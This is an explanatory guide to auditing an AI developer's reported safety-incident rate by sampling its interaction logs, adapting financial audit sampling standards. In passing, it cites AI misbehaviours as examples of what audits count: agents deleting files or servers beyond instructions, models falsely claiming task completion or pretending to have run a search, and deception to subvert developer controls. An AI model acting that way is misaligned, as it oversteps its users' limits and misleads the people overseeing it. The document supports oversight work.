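# Auditing an AI developer's reported safety-incident rate by sampling its interaction logs

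## What an incident-rate audit checks and the audit rules it borrows

An incident-rate audit is an independent check on an AI developer's published figure for how often its system misbehaves in use. The developer records the system's interactions with users, counts as incidents those that meet its written definition of a safety failure, and divides that count by the total number of interactions to get the reported rate. A failure might be a chatbot explaining how to build a weapon, or a software agent deleting files that its user told it to keep. The auditor closely reads a sample of the recorded interactions to find out whether the true rate could be much higher than the reported one.

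Financial auditors have worked this way for decades. They give opinions on company accounts that summarize millions of transactions, most of which they never look at, and they follow written rules on how to choose a sample and what to conclude from it. Much of that guidance also applies to AI systems, although some of its assumptions fit them badly.

### The reported rate and the log behind it

The record is the interaction log. A chatbot's log typically holds the user's messages, the system's replies, the time, the model version and some identifier for the account. An agent, an AI system that acts through software tools, needs a fuller log because its actions may cause harm that leaves no trace in the text. Of 12 agent systems compared in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026), 11 capture what the tools returned, 9 capture changes to files, and only 7 capture structured logs,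 which a program can search field by field. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a company's agent whose email-sending component keeps no structured record of its use, which makes later accountability harder or impossible. An email that was never logged cannot appear in a sample of the log, so the audit's conclusion covers only what was logged.

Outsiders currently have little evidence beyond what the developer reports. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which seldom reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. This proposal gained practical importance in 2026, when several developers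 committed to the White House that they would hire outside auditors. An incident-rate audit covers a small part of what Brundage and colleagues propose. It tests one claim, largely by the developer's own measures, whereas they want auditors to be free to set their own. A developer can therefore define incidents narrowly and publish a low rate that passes the audit but gives the public little information.

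The following example is invented. A developer logs 40 million conversations in one quarter and reports 5 incidents per 10,000 conversations, or 20,000 incidents in all. The auditor is willing to accept the report if the true rate is no higher than 10 per 10,000, or 40,000 incidents. This maximum is called the tolerable rate. The auditor also accepts a 5 percent risk that the sample will support the report even though the true rate is above the tolerable rate.

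Reading 40 million conversations carefully, at three minutes each, would take two million hours, or about a year's work for a thousand people. Software is much faster. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the company's monitor went through tens of millions of agent coding sessions in about five months, and about 1,000 conversations went on to human reviewers. But the reported rate may well come from a monitor of this kind, and running the same monitor again would reproduce its mistakes. The auditor therefore needs a careful reading that does not depend on the developer's tools, which is feasible for several thousand conversations.

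### The two sampling standards

Most of the rules come from two documents. The first is *AS 2315*, which governs sampling in audits of companies listed in the United States. It comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for those companies' auditors and inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The second is ISA 530, the sampling standard in the International Standards on Auditing, which many other countries use. National regulators publish their own editions, such as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022). Both documents concern financial statements, and neither binds anyone who audits an AI incident rate. They are useful here because they require the auditor to define an error and set the acceptable level of risk in advance. Otherwise, the auditor and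 a developer disappointed by the results would argue over both.

The PCAOB defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in a group in order to evaluate some characteristic of the group. IAASA's definition also requires that every sampling unit, the item the auditor draws and counts (here a conversation), have a chance of selection. Browsing forty striking conversations is useful for getting a feel for the chatbot, but it is not sampling and supports no conclusion about the other 40 million.

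Under ISA 530, sampling is statistical only if the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results, including to measure sampling risk. A sample of any size is nonstatistical if the auditor selects items by judgment, or selects them at random but evaluates the results by judgment. The PCAOB accepts both approaches and lets auditors choose between them based on cost and effectiveness, since statistical sampling requires training and more elaborate design. It also expects a properly designed nonstatistical sample to be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger.

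Random selection is the clear choice for an incident-rate audit. The conversations are already in a database, and a program can draw ten thousand of them with hardly more effort than ten. The auditor's 5 percent risk is also meaningful only if the auditor can calculate it, and that calculation requires random selection.

### Sampling risk and nonsampling risk

Sampling risk is the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion because the auditor examined only part of the population. Suppose the reported rate predicts five incidents in 10,000 conversations, and the auditor draws that many at random and accepts the report if no more than five are incidents. If the true rate is just above 10 per 10,000, about 7 percent of such samples will still contain five or fewer incidents, and the auditor will accept a report that should have failed. This error is called incorrect acceptance. If the report is accurate,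 about 38 percent of samples will contain six or more incidents, and the auditor will reject a correct figure, which is called incorrect rejection. This plan therefore exceeds the 5 percent limit on incorrect acceptance and also rejects accurate reports too often. A larger sample reduces both risks, but the auditor also needs to choose the pass mark more carefully than by copying the reported rate.

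The standards treat incorrect acceptance as the more serious error. The PCAOB reasons that an incorrect rejection mostly wastes effort, since the auditor will ordinarily do more work and reach the right answer. After an incorrect acceptance, the auditor has no reason to check again. The argument also applies to AI logs, provided the auditor can draw more conversations before publishing a verdict.

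Where does the 5 percent come from? An appendix to AS 2315 offers a simple model, which PCAOB describes as an aid to planning and not a complete formula:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

TD is the allowable risk of incorrect acceptance for the sample. AR is the overall risk the auditor is willing to take of missing an error as large as the tolerable one. IR, the inherent risk, is how prone the figure is to such an error before any controls operate. CR is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch the error, and AP is the risk that the auditor's other checks also miss it. With AR at 5 percent and the other three at 100 percent, TD is 5 percent. If the auditor believes that the company's controls would catch such an error half the time (CR of 50 percent) and that other checks would miss it 30 percent of the time (AP of 30 percent), TD rises to 33 percent and the auditor can use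 a much smaller sample.

In allowing a 5 percent risk, the invented auditor therefore relies on neither the developer's safeguards nor any other evidence, which seems the right starting point. In a footnote, PCAOB cautions auditors against using risk levels from other fields, because a financial audit combines many interrelated tests. The same caution applies to using financial-audit risk levels in other fields. An AI auditor who has only the log, and can't write to customers or banks for confirmation, has little reason to allow the 33 percent that a financial auditor might justify.

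Nonsampling risk covers every source of error other than sampling. Paragraph .11 of AS 2315 deals with it, and an amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026. The new wording is among the amendments to other standards in PCAOB's *Quality Control Standard (QC 1000)* (2024). PCAOB (2026) revised QC 1000 again in September. Prickett (2026) reported in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* that the Securities and Exchange Commission had approved the revisions without moving the December date.

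The amended paragraph keeps the point that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a material error. One cause is an unsuitable procedure. In the PCAOB's example, confirming recorded receivables (the sums customers owe according to the books) will not reveal unrecorded ones. An incident auditor would make the same mistake by sampling from the developer's list of 20,000 reported incidents. That sample could show that some entries do not belong on the list, but it could not reveal incidents the developer missed, so the auditor has to sample from all 40 million conversations. Another cause is that the auditor examines an error and does not recognize it.

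The paragraph ends by saying that nonsampling risk "can be reduced to a negligible level" through adequate planning and supervision and the proper conduct of a firm's audit. The amendment to this sentence only drops a cross-reference to a standard that PCAOB is rescinding and shortens "audit practice" to "audit". A version from August 1983 in PCAOB's archive gives the same assurance in nearly the same words. The risk model above depends on this assurance, since a note to the appendix sets nonsampling risk at negligible. That assumption may be fair for invoices and bank statements, but it is much less safe for conversations, where a reviewer has to judge whether a reply was harmful and will sometimes be wrong.

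### Tests of controls and tests of details

Financial auditors use samples for two main purposes. In a test of controls, they estimate the rate of deviations from a safeguard, such as a rule that a manager approves every large payment. In a test of details, they estimate the error in a recorded amount, as a sum of money.

In one PCAOB example, an auditor tests a control with a tolerable deviation rate of 5 percent. If a sample of 60 items has no deviations, the auditor can conclude that the risk that the true rate exceeds 5 percent is acceptably low. Two or more deviations may lead to the opposite conclusion. In another example, an auditor tests a recorded amount by taking every twentieth item from a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 in the 50 items sampled. The auditor divides $3,000 by the sampled fraction, 1/20, to get a projected overstatement of $60,000, then compares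 this with the tolerable misstatement, which is a limit in dollars.

An incident-rate audit has features of both.

| | Test of controls | Test of details | Incident-rate audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding for each item | The safeguard worked or failed | The size of the error in dollars | Incident or no incident |
| Result | A rate | An amount | A rate, and a count for the quarter |
| Limit | Tolerable rate of deviation | Tolerable misstatement | Tolerable rate (10 per 10,000 in the example) |
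| What is at stake | How far to rely on the safeguard | Whether a recorded figure is right | Whether a published figure is right |

An incident-rate audit takes its arithmetic from tests of controls. Each conversation either is an incident or is not, so the rate in the sample serves as the projected rate for the population, as IAASA notes for control tests. (This holds for a simple random sample; projection is harder when conversations have unequal chances of selection.) The purpose is closer to that of a test of details, because the auditor is checking a published number. A control deviation is only a warning sign, since, as PCAOB points out, a payment without evidence of approval may still be proper. Deviations therefore usually produce misstatements at a lower rate. An incident missing from the developer's count is itself a misstatement, because it makes the published total wrong by one.

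An incident rate also counts a mildly improper answer the same as a dangerous one, whereas a total in dollars automatically gives large misstatements more weight than small ones. Both standards require the auditor to consider the nature and cause of errors as well as their number, and this requirement therefore matters more in an incident audit.

The customary sample sizes are too small for an incident-rate audit. At the tolerable rate of 10 per 10,000, a random sample of 60 conversations would contain no incident about 94 percent of the time. At the reported rate of 5 per 10,000, the figure is 97 percent, so finding no incidents in a sample of 60 is almost no help in deciding which rate is true. Small samples can work in AI audits that look for more common failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checks on how well people understand research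 that AI systems help to carry out, with some chosen at random or by stratified sampling. A 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 checks if a quarter of such checks would end in failure, and 90 if 5 percent would. In those audits, one failure is enough to trigger closer scrutiny. In an incident-rate audit, a single incident adds nothing new because the developer has already admitted to 20,000, so the auditor has to find enough incidents to tell one low rate from another.

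### The steps of the audit

The auditor first defines an incident, chooses the unit to count, and checks that the log is complete. The auditor then calculates the sample size from the tolerable rate, the expected rate and the risk of incorrect acceptance. Next, the auditor divides the log into strata, which are groups of similar conversations, draws a random sample from each, and decides how to use any conversations the developer has already picked out. Reviewers judge every sampled conversation against the definition and investigate the cause of each incident. The auditor projects the results to the whole log and calculates the upper bound, the highest true rate still compatible with the sample, allowing for incidents that cluster and for a rate that changes during the quarter. If the upper bound is no higher than the tolerable rate, the sample supports the report. Finally, the auditor writes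 an opinion.

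## Defining the incident, the unit of count and the complete log

The auditor makes several decisions before sampling any conversations, starting with what counts as an incident. A larger sample cannot correct a mistake in these decisions.

### A definition two reviewers could apply

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus as of July 2025 on what an AI "incident" was, so the auditor has no standard definition to use. Their working definition covers both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. They do not suggest that it is ready to apply as it stands, and it would be hard to apply to a log, which records what the system wrote or did but seldom what happened to the user afterwards. A definition for an incident-rate audit has to describe behavior that a reviewer can see in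 the log, whether or not harm followed.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tracked 20 categories of undesired behavior in ChatGPT. They defined the self-harm category as "unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide", and another category covers the model's false claims to have completed a task. An AI grader applied a written prompt for each category, and the team froze the prompts before measuring.

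Human reviewers need more than a one-line description of an incident. They need a written rule that settles borderline cases in advance, including unverified claims about the user's job, requests framed as fiction, and information that anyone can find in a library. Suppose a user who claims to be a nurse asks which doses of a drug are lethal, and the chatbot lists them and adds a crisis hotline number. Without such a rule, reviewers will disagree about whether this is unsafe assistance. Some disagreement will remain even with one, since clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

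The rule for what counts as an incident also has to match the evidence available to the reviewer. The guidance to ISA 530, in the older edition reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, advises auditors to consider the evidence they are seeking when they define a deviation. Williams and colleagues define fabricated facts as cases where the model presents something as true although its private reasoning indicates otherwise. A reviewer whose log omits the reasoning cannot apply that definition. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld the reasoning from an automated grader in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), the error in their predicted rates of concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

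The definition of an incident can change the reported rate more than sampling error does. For the model GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 self-harm failures and 322.3 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies. From the same log, a developer that counts only self-harm failures will report a rate 87 times lower than one that counts only fabricated facts. The auditor therefore needs a dated copy of the definition used for the published figure, and tests the figure against that definition even if a later version is better.

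Under the developer's rule in the invented example, a conversation is an incident if at least one reply gives instructions specific enough to help someone injure themselves or another person. A conversation with several such replies still counts as one incident.

### Rates and legally reportable events

Two sets of rules already make developers report incidents to governments, but neither produces a rate. The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its ninth commitment, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits them to reporting serious incidents to the authorities as they occur, although one report may cover several similar incidents that happen close together. After learning of their model's involvement, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical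 infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the term "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, lists four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), resulting in death or injury
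- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The office will produce an annual summary starting in 2027, but the law does not require developers to state how many interactions the incidents came from. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a developer that reports four incidents has a more dangerous system than one that reports two, or just twice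 as many users.

Separate reports make sense for very rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that its simulations, based on about 1.3 million conversations, cannot be expected to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of ten thousand conversations is even less likely to include a catastrophe. The 20,000 incidents in the invented example are common enough to sample, and probably few if any would meet California's definition.

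The number of legally reported events is also a poor check on a published rate. US hospitals have had similar reporting duties for years. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a report by federal health inspectors at HHS OIG, examined 94 harm events that hospitals had recorded internally. Only 15 fell under an external reporting requirement, and the hospitals had reported 5 of those. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an AI auditor who finds no reports in a government file has only weak evidence that no incidents occurred.

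### Messages, conversations, users or agent runs

A rate also depends on what the developer divides by. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07 percent of users active in a given week but in only 0.01 percent of messages. The first figure is seven times the second, even though the description of the signs is the same, because a user counts if any one of their many messages shows them.

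For suicide, the figures are 0.15 percent of weekly users and 0.05 percent of messages, but they differ in definition as well as unit. The user figure covers conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. A reader therefore cannot tell how much of the threefold gap comes from the unit and how much from the definition.

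None of these figures is an incident rate, because they count distressed users, not bad replies. A message from a suicidal user may get an excellent answer. OpenAI reported that its latest update had cut undesired replies by 65 to 80 percent, but didn't give the level before or after. Williams and colleagues later supplied levels, including 5.6 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies for the first GPT-5 model. The suicide figure of 0.05 percent, or 50 per 100,000 messages, is about nine times as high, so mistaking it for a failure rate would be a serious error. The two numbers cover different parts of the traffic, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a failure rate for suicidal users.

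The same effect appears in the invented example if the average conversation has five replies and the developer had eight million users that quarter.

| Unit | Number in the quarter | Number with an incident | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 200 million | 24,000 | 1.2 |
| Conversation | 40 million | 20,000 | 5 |
| User | 8 million | 16,000 | 20 |

All three rates are correct. A developer that wants to look safe will publish the first, and the auditor then has to convert the tolerable rate to the same unit, since 10 per 10,000 replies is a far looser limit than 10 per 10,000 conversations. A rate per user also needs a time period. With a fixed set of users, OpenAI's weekly 0.15 percent would still be 0.15 percent over a 13-week quarter if the same people showed suicidal signs every week, but 1.95 percent if different people did each week.

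To test a published figure, the auditor should normally sample the unit that the developer counted. If the auditor can choose, each unit has drawbacks. Replies take longer to review than they appear to, because a reviewer usually has to read the preceding conversation to judge one. Replies from the same conversation also tend to fail together, so a sample of them contains less information than its size suggests. Conversations include the context but vary enormously in length, and one that a user resumes every evening for a month has many chances to go wrong. Users are the best unit for harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, but reviewers must read months of a person's private messages.

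For agents, the natural unit is the run, which is everything the agent does on one assignment. A run can involve hundreds of tool calls, according to Williams and colleagues, so reviewing one may take an hour or more. The rule has to specify where a run begins and ends, whether it includes work the agent hands to other agents, and how to count incidents within it. If an agent deletes three servers that the user never mentioned, a rate per run should count one incident and a rate per action should count three.

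The invented audit uses conversations, because the developer's figure does.

### Sampling the list and sampling the log

Sampling the developer's list of 20,000 incidents can expose false entries but not omissions. The PCAOB tells auditors looking for omissions to sample a source that includes the missing items (AS 2315, paragraph .17). For example, to find sales missing from a company's books, an auditor samples shipping documents and looks for the matching sales. Similarly, an incident auditor samples the log and checks whether each incident found there is on the list.

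If the auditor draws 400 entries from the incident list and 40 do not meet the definition, about 10 percent of the list is false and the developer has overstated its rate. Even if all 400 were genuine, the developer could have missed another 20,000 incidents, which would bring the true rate up to the tolerable limit of 10 per 10,000. Sampling the list measures a monitor's precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe) but not its recall (the share of unsafe conversations that it flags). OpenAI notes that it has to accept some false alarms to get useful recall.

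The US hospital inspectors tested in the more demanding direction. They first identified harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, then checked whether the hospitals' own incident systems had captured them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that the hospitals missed half. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the survey covered 266 events, of which 49 percent were absent and another 16 percent were unclear, so the hospitals had definitely captured only about a third. For 46 percent of the missed events, staff had not considered what happened to be harm, so the problem was more how they defined harm than how diligently they reported it.

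The hospitals relied on busy nurses to fill in forms, but an AI developer's monitor reads conversations automatically, so its miss rate could be much lower. It could also be higher for kinds of failure that nobody trained the monitor to recognize. If a developer missed half its incidents, as the hospitals did, its true rate would be about twice the reported one, which is the most the auditor will tolerate in the example.

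An incident-rate audit mainly has to guard against understatement, so the auditor should draw most of the interactions they read from the log, but a small sample from the incident list is still worthwhile. If 5,000 false entries offset 5,000 omissions, the published rate is right by luck, and the auditor should know that before relying on the monitor for anything else.

Before either test, the auditor should recompute the published rate from the list and the log. This takes minutes and can catch large errors. When Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts, they entered the earlier model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. They found the mistake themselves, corrected it, and disclosed that it had favored their method.

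### Whether the log is complete

A sample drawn from the log can't include interactions that are missing from it. The ISA 530 guidance therefore tells auditors to obtain evidence that the population they sample from is complete.

AI logs have gaps for several reasons. Developers delete some conversations after a set time or at the user's request. Some business customers have terms that forbid the developer from storing their traffic. Other users opt out of having their data used to improve models, and the developer may then keep their conversations but exclude them from its safety measurements. The developer also has no record of conversations with models that customers run on their own computers.

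Williams and colleagues are unusually open about such gaps. They used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allowed their data to be used to improve models, and left out:

- Temporary Chats
- ChatGPT Enterprise
- the programming interface through which other companies use the models
- the coding agent Codex, apart from a separate test on employees' coding sessions
- other traffic from OpenAI's employees
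- conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process.

They say their rates best represent this filtered slice. An auditor could test those rates on the same slice. If a developer measures a slice but publishes the result as the rate for its whole system, the auditor has to either obtain the excluded traffic or get the developer to narrow the claim.

The auditor looks for gaps that the developer has not mentioned by comparing the log with counts kept for other purposes. The most precise counts usually come from the gateway, the software that receives each request and passes it to a model. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes production records of this type, which list each request's anonymized account, model, serving machine, and start and finish times. Such records can exist even where a contract forbids storing the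 text. In that data, the ten largest accounts sent 77 to 87 percent of the requests, so if an average account in that group had a no-logging contract, the log would be missing about 8 percent of all traffic.

Billing records are less detailed but harder to falsify, because a developer that leaves requests out of them loses money. However, they do not cover free users. Computing time covers all users, but the work per request varies so much that the auditor can use it to detect only large gaps. The auditor can also open ordinary accounts, hold 300 conversations over the quarter, and check whether they appear in the log. If all 300 do, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the log is missing less than 1 percent of conversations of that kind. This test does not cover business customers.

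In the invented example, the gateway counted 206 million requests and the log contains 200 million replies. The auditor traces 4 million of the missing 6 million to customers with no-logging contracts and 1.5 million to conversations that users deleted. The auditor cannot read either group, but a claim about "all conversations" still includes them. The remaining half million is unexplained, and the developer should account for it before the audit continues.

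The auditor should arrange all this before the quarter begins. The Code of Practice notes that information about a serious incident may be lost or overwritten before the developer learns of it. The Code requires developers to keep what they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, but this duty does not cover the millions of uneventful conversations that an incident-rate audit also needs.

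### Sampled conversations that cannot be read

Some conversations will have an entry in the index but no readable text. Financial auditors face the same problem when an invoice is missing. Under paragraph .40 of AS 2315, an auditor testing controls should consider why the item is missing and ordinarily count it as a deviation. ISA 530, in the edition published by the UK's Financial Reporting Council, has a similar rule for both tests of controls and tests of details, unless a suitable alternative procedure is available. It allows the auditor to replace an item only if the procedure does not apply to it. That might cover a conversation that a user opened but never typed in, but not one whose text has been lost.

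The rule is strict because a company could otherwise hide its worst transactions by losing the paperwork. It works reasonably well at the error rates typical of financial audits. In a sample of 60 payments with a tolerable rate of 5 percent, one missing voucher counts as one deviation, and in the PCAOB's example only two or more deviations count as a likely failure.

Counting unreadable conversations as incidents is unworkable at AI incident rates. Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 conversations and 200 of them (2 percent) are unreadable. If the report is accurate, the other 9,800 should contain about five incidents. Counting the unreadable ones as incidents gives 205 in 10,000, which is 41 times the reported rate and 20 times the tolerable rate. The developer would fail even if its system had caused no incidents. With an accurate report and no allowance for sampling risk, it could still pass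 only if about 5 or fewer of the 10,000 conversations were unreadable.

Dropping the 200 and drawing replacements is no better, because it assumes that the missing conversations are as safe as the rest. Paragraph .25, which covers tests of details, is more useful. It lets the auditor leave missing items unexamined if counting them as errors would not change the conclusion. Otherwise, the auditor should consider other procedures that would provide enough evidence for a conclusion, and should also consider what the reasons for the gap imply about fraud and management's integrity.

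A simple calculation shows how much those other procedures have to establish. With 98 percent of conversations at 5 per 10,000, the overall rate reaches the tolerable 10 only if the missing 2 percent have a rate of

(10 − 0.98 × 5) / 0.02 = 255 per 10,000

or 51 times the rate in the rest. Whether that is believable depends on why the text is missing. If a storage fault wiped one server for an afternoon, the lost conversations were probably ordinary, and the auditor can check this by comparing their accounts, models and lengths with those of the readable ones. If users deleted them, some may have done so because the conversation was embarrassing or frightening, and a higher rate is likely. If the developer's safety team removes the text of conversations that it flags as dangerous, a rate of 255 per 10,000 would be no surprise at all. In that case the auditor should ask for backup copies,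 or at least for the monitor's stored verdicts on the missing conversations, and should not accept the published rate without them.

The auditor can find more of these gaps by drawing the sample from the gateway's records instead of the stored text. Every conversation the system served then has a chance of selection, and if the sample includes one that wasn't logged, someone has to explain why its text is missing.

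## Setting the tolerable rate and the sample size

The number of conversations the auditor must read depends on the tolerable rate, the risk of incorrect acceptance and the expected rate, which is the incident rate the auditor assumes when planning. In the invented example, the tolerable rate is 10 per 10,000, the risk is 5 percent, and the expected rate is the developer's own figure of 5 per 10,000.

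### Samples expected to contain no incidents

The simplest case is the PCAOB's example of a control test, with a tolerable rate of 5 percent and no deviations in 60 items. If exactly 5 percent of a company's payments lacked the required approval, each payment drawn at random would have a 95 percent chance of being in order. The chance of drawing 60 that were all in order would be

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

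or 4.6 percent, and it would be lower still if more payments lacked approval. An auditor who relies on the control only after a clean sample of 60 therefore has less than a 5 percent risk of relying on one that fails too often.

PCAOB does not discuss what a single deviation would mean. At a true rate of 5 percent, about 19 percent of samples of 60 would contain no more than one deviation, so one deviation is too many to conclude, at a 5 percent risk, that the true rate is below 5 percent. The tables in *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, give an upper bound of 7.7 percent after one deviation in 60 items, which is also above 5 percent.

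The same reasoning works for any tolerable rate p and any risk β. A clean sample of n items is strong enough if

(1 − p)^n ≤ β, which means n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. At a 5 percent risk, ln β is almost exactly −3, so the formula shrinks to

n ≈ 3 / p

At a 10 percent risk the 3 becomes 2.3, and at 1 percent it becomes 4.6.

| Tolerable rate | Sample size if no incidents turn up | Reading time at three minutes each |
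|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 60 | 3 hours |
| 1 percent | 300 | 15 hours |
| 0.1 percent (10 per 10,000) | 3,000 | 150 hours |
| 0.01 percent (1 per 10,000) | 30,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 per million | 3 million | 150,000 hours |

One full-time reader would need about 75 years to read the sample in the last row. Financial auditors rarely need a sample larger than the one in the first row. Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed six large accounting firms for *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015). The firms that gave figures for control tests used tolerable rates of 5 to 10 percent and nearly always planned on finding no deviations, which leads to samples of 22 to 59 items.

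Safety tests of AI models can easily be too small for the rates in the lower rows of the table. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful output, and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, which takes 299 clean trials. It is far too small for the rates in the invented example, 10 and 5 per 10,000. Kaur compares the same two rates and finds that a clean result on 520 prompts is 77 percent as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it hardly helps to tell them apart.

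Automated graders can handle much larger samples. OpenAI estimates misbehavior rates in production from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. If a grader found no incidents in 200,000 conversations and had missed none, the upper bound on the incident rate would be 1.5 per 100,000.

The size of the log hardly affects the sample size needed, provided the log is much larger than the sample. AICPA calculates that a test that needs 93 items from a population of 5,000 needs the same number from 100,000, and it advises auditors to treat any population above 5,000 as infinite. That threshold suits samples of about 100 items, or 2 percent of 5,000. For a sample of 12,000 conversations, the equivalent threshold is about 600,000. The invented log, with 40 million conversations, is well above this, but a small developer's log might not be.

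### Allowing for the incidents already reported

Under the zero-find rule, the hypothetical auditor could read 3,000 conversations and accept the report if none was an incident. But at the reported rate, 3,000 conversations should contain 1.5 incidents on average, and 78 percent of such samples would contain at least one, so the auditor would reject most truthful reports of that rate. The auditor therefore needs a larger sample and a rule that allows some incidents in it.

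To find the right size, the auditor uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare events turn up in a large number of independent trials. If a sample of n conversations comes from a log with incident rate p, the average number of incidents is λ = np, and the chance of finding k or fewer is

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^k/k!)

The upper limit for k finds is the λ at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For no finds it is 3.00, as before. For one find, the auditor solves e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05 and gets 4.74. AICPA prints these limits for up to 20 finds at nine levels of risk, rounding some up slightly. The auditor divides the limit for each pass mark by the tolerable rate to get the sample size.

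| Most incidents allowed (pass mark) | Upper limit at 5 percent risk | Sample size for 10 per 10,000 | Incidents expected at 5 per 10,000 | Chance that an accurate report passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4,740 | 2.4 | 32% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6,300 | 3.1 | 39% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7,750 | 3.9 | 46% |
| 4 | 9.15 | 9,150 | 4.6 | 52% |
| 5 | 10.51 | 10,510 | 5.3 | 57% |
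| 6 | 11.84 | 11,840 | 5.9 | 62% |
| 17 | 25.50 | 25,500 | 12.7 | 90% |

Six is the lowest pass mark that is no lower than the number of incidents the auditor expects to find. The hypothetical auditor rounds the sample up to 12,000. If the reported rate is true, the sample should contain six incidents. Finding six gives an upper bound of 11.84 / 12,000, or 9.9 per 10,000, just below the tolerable rate. Reading the sample takes about 600 hours.

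This plan keeps the risk of incorrect acceptance below 5 percent, but an accurate report still has a 39 percent chance of failing. This is because a random sample will often contain seven or more incidents when the average is six. Few developers would agree to such an audit unless the auditor could do more work after a bad result. A sample of 25,500 with a pass mark of 17 cuts the chance of failing to about 10 percent, but more than doubles the amount of reading.

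An auditor might start with a sample of 12,000 and read more only if the first result is bad. Auditors call this sequential sampling, and the AICPA warns them not to use the ordinary tables for it, because each extra look at the data is another chance to accept a bad report. Suppose the auditor accepts the report on six or fewer incidents in 12,000, and otherwise continues to 25,500 and accepts on 17 or fewer in total. If the true rate is 10 per 10,000, each test alone would accept the report at most 5 percent of the time, but the two together would accept it about 8 percent of the time.

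Slightly stricter pass marks solve this. If the auditor stops after 12,000 conversations only when they contain five or fewer incidents, and otherwise requires 16 or fewer in all 25,500, the combined risk is about 4.4 percent. An accurate report then passes 86 percent of the time, and the auditor reads about 19,500 conversations on average. The auditor has to write down both pass marks before reading any conversations. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which US government auditors use, generally advises consulting a sampling specialist when a test involves complex statistical concepts, and that would be sensible here. For a fixed sample, standard software is enough. R Documentation's *Sample sizes for an attribute sample in an audit* describes a function that takes the tolerable rate, the pass mark and the confidence level, although it assumes a population of 5,000 unless the user enters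 another figure.

The invented audit uses the simpler fixed sample of 12,000 conversations, with a pass mark of six.

The expected rate affects how many conversations reviewers must read, but not how strong a pass is as evidence, since the upper limit for a given sample size and number of incidents found does not depend on it. If the auditor expects too few incidents, the sample will be too small and an accurate report will probably fail, while expecting too many means reviewers read more than they need to. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), the Australian edition of ISA 530, suggests basing the expected rate on knowledge of the company's controls or on examining a small number of items. A small pilot is little use for incidents this rare, because at the reported rate 78 percent of pilots of 500 conversations would find none.

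Forecasts can also be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted that 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies would involve "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The rate in production was 35.2 per 100,000. The reported rate is usually the best starting point, but a higher figure is better if there is reason to think the developer undercounts. If the reported rate is above the tolerable rate, there is no point in drawing a sample to test it.

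The required sample grows quickly as the expected rate approaches the tolerable rate. If the auditor expected 8 incidents per 10,000 instead of 5, the sample would have to be about 70,000.

### Choosing a tolerable rate without a money amount

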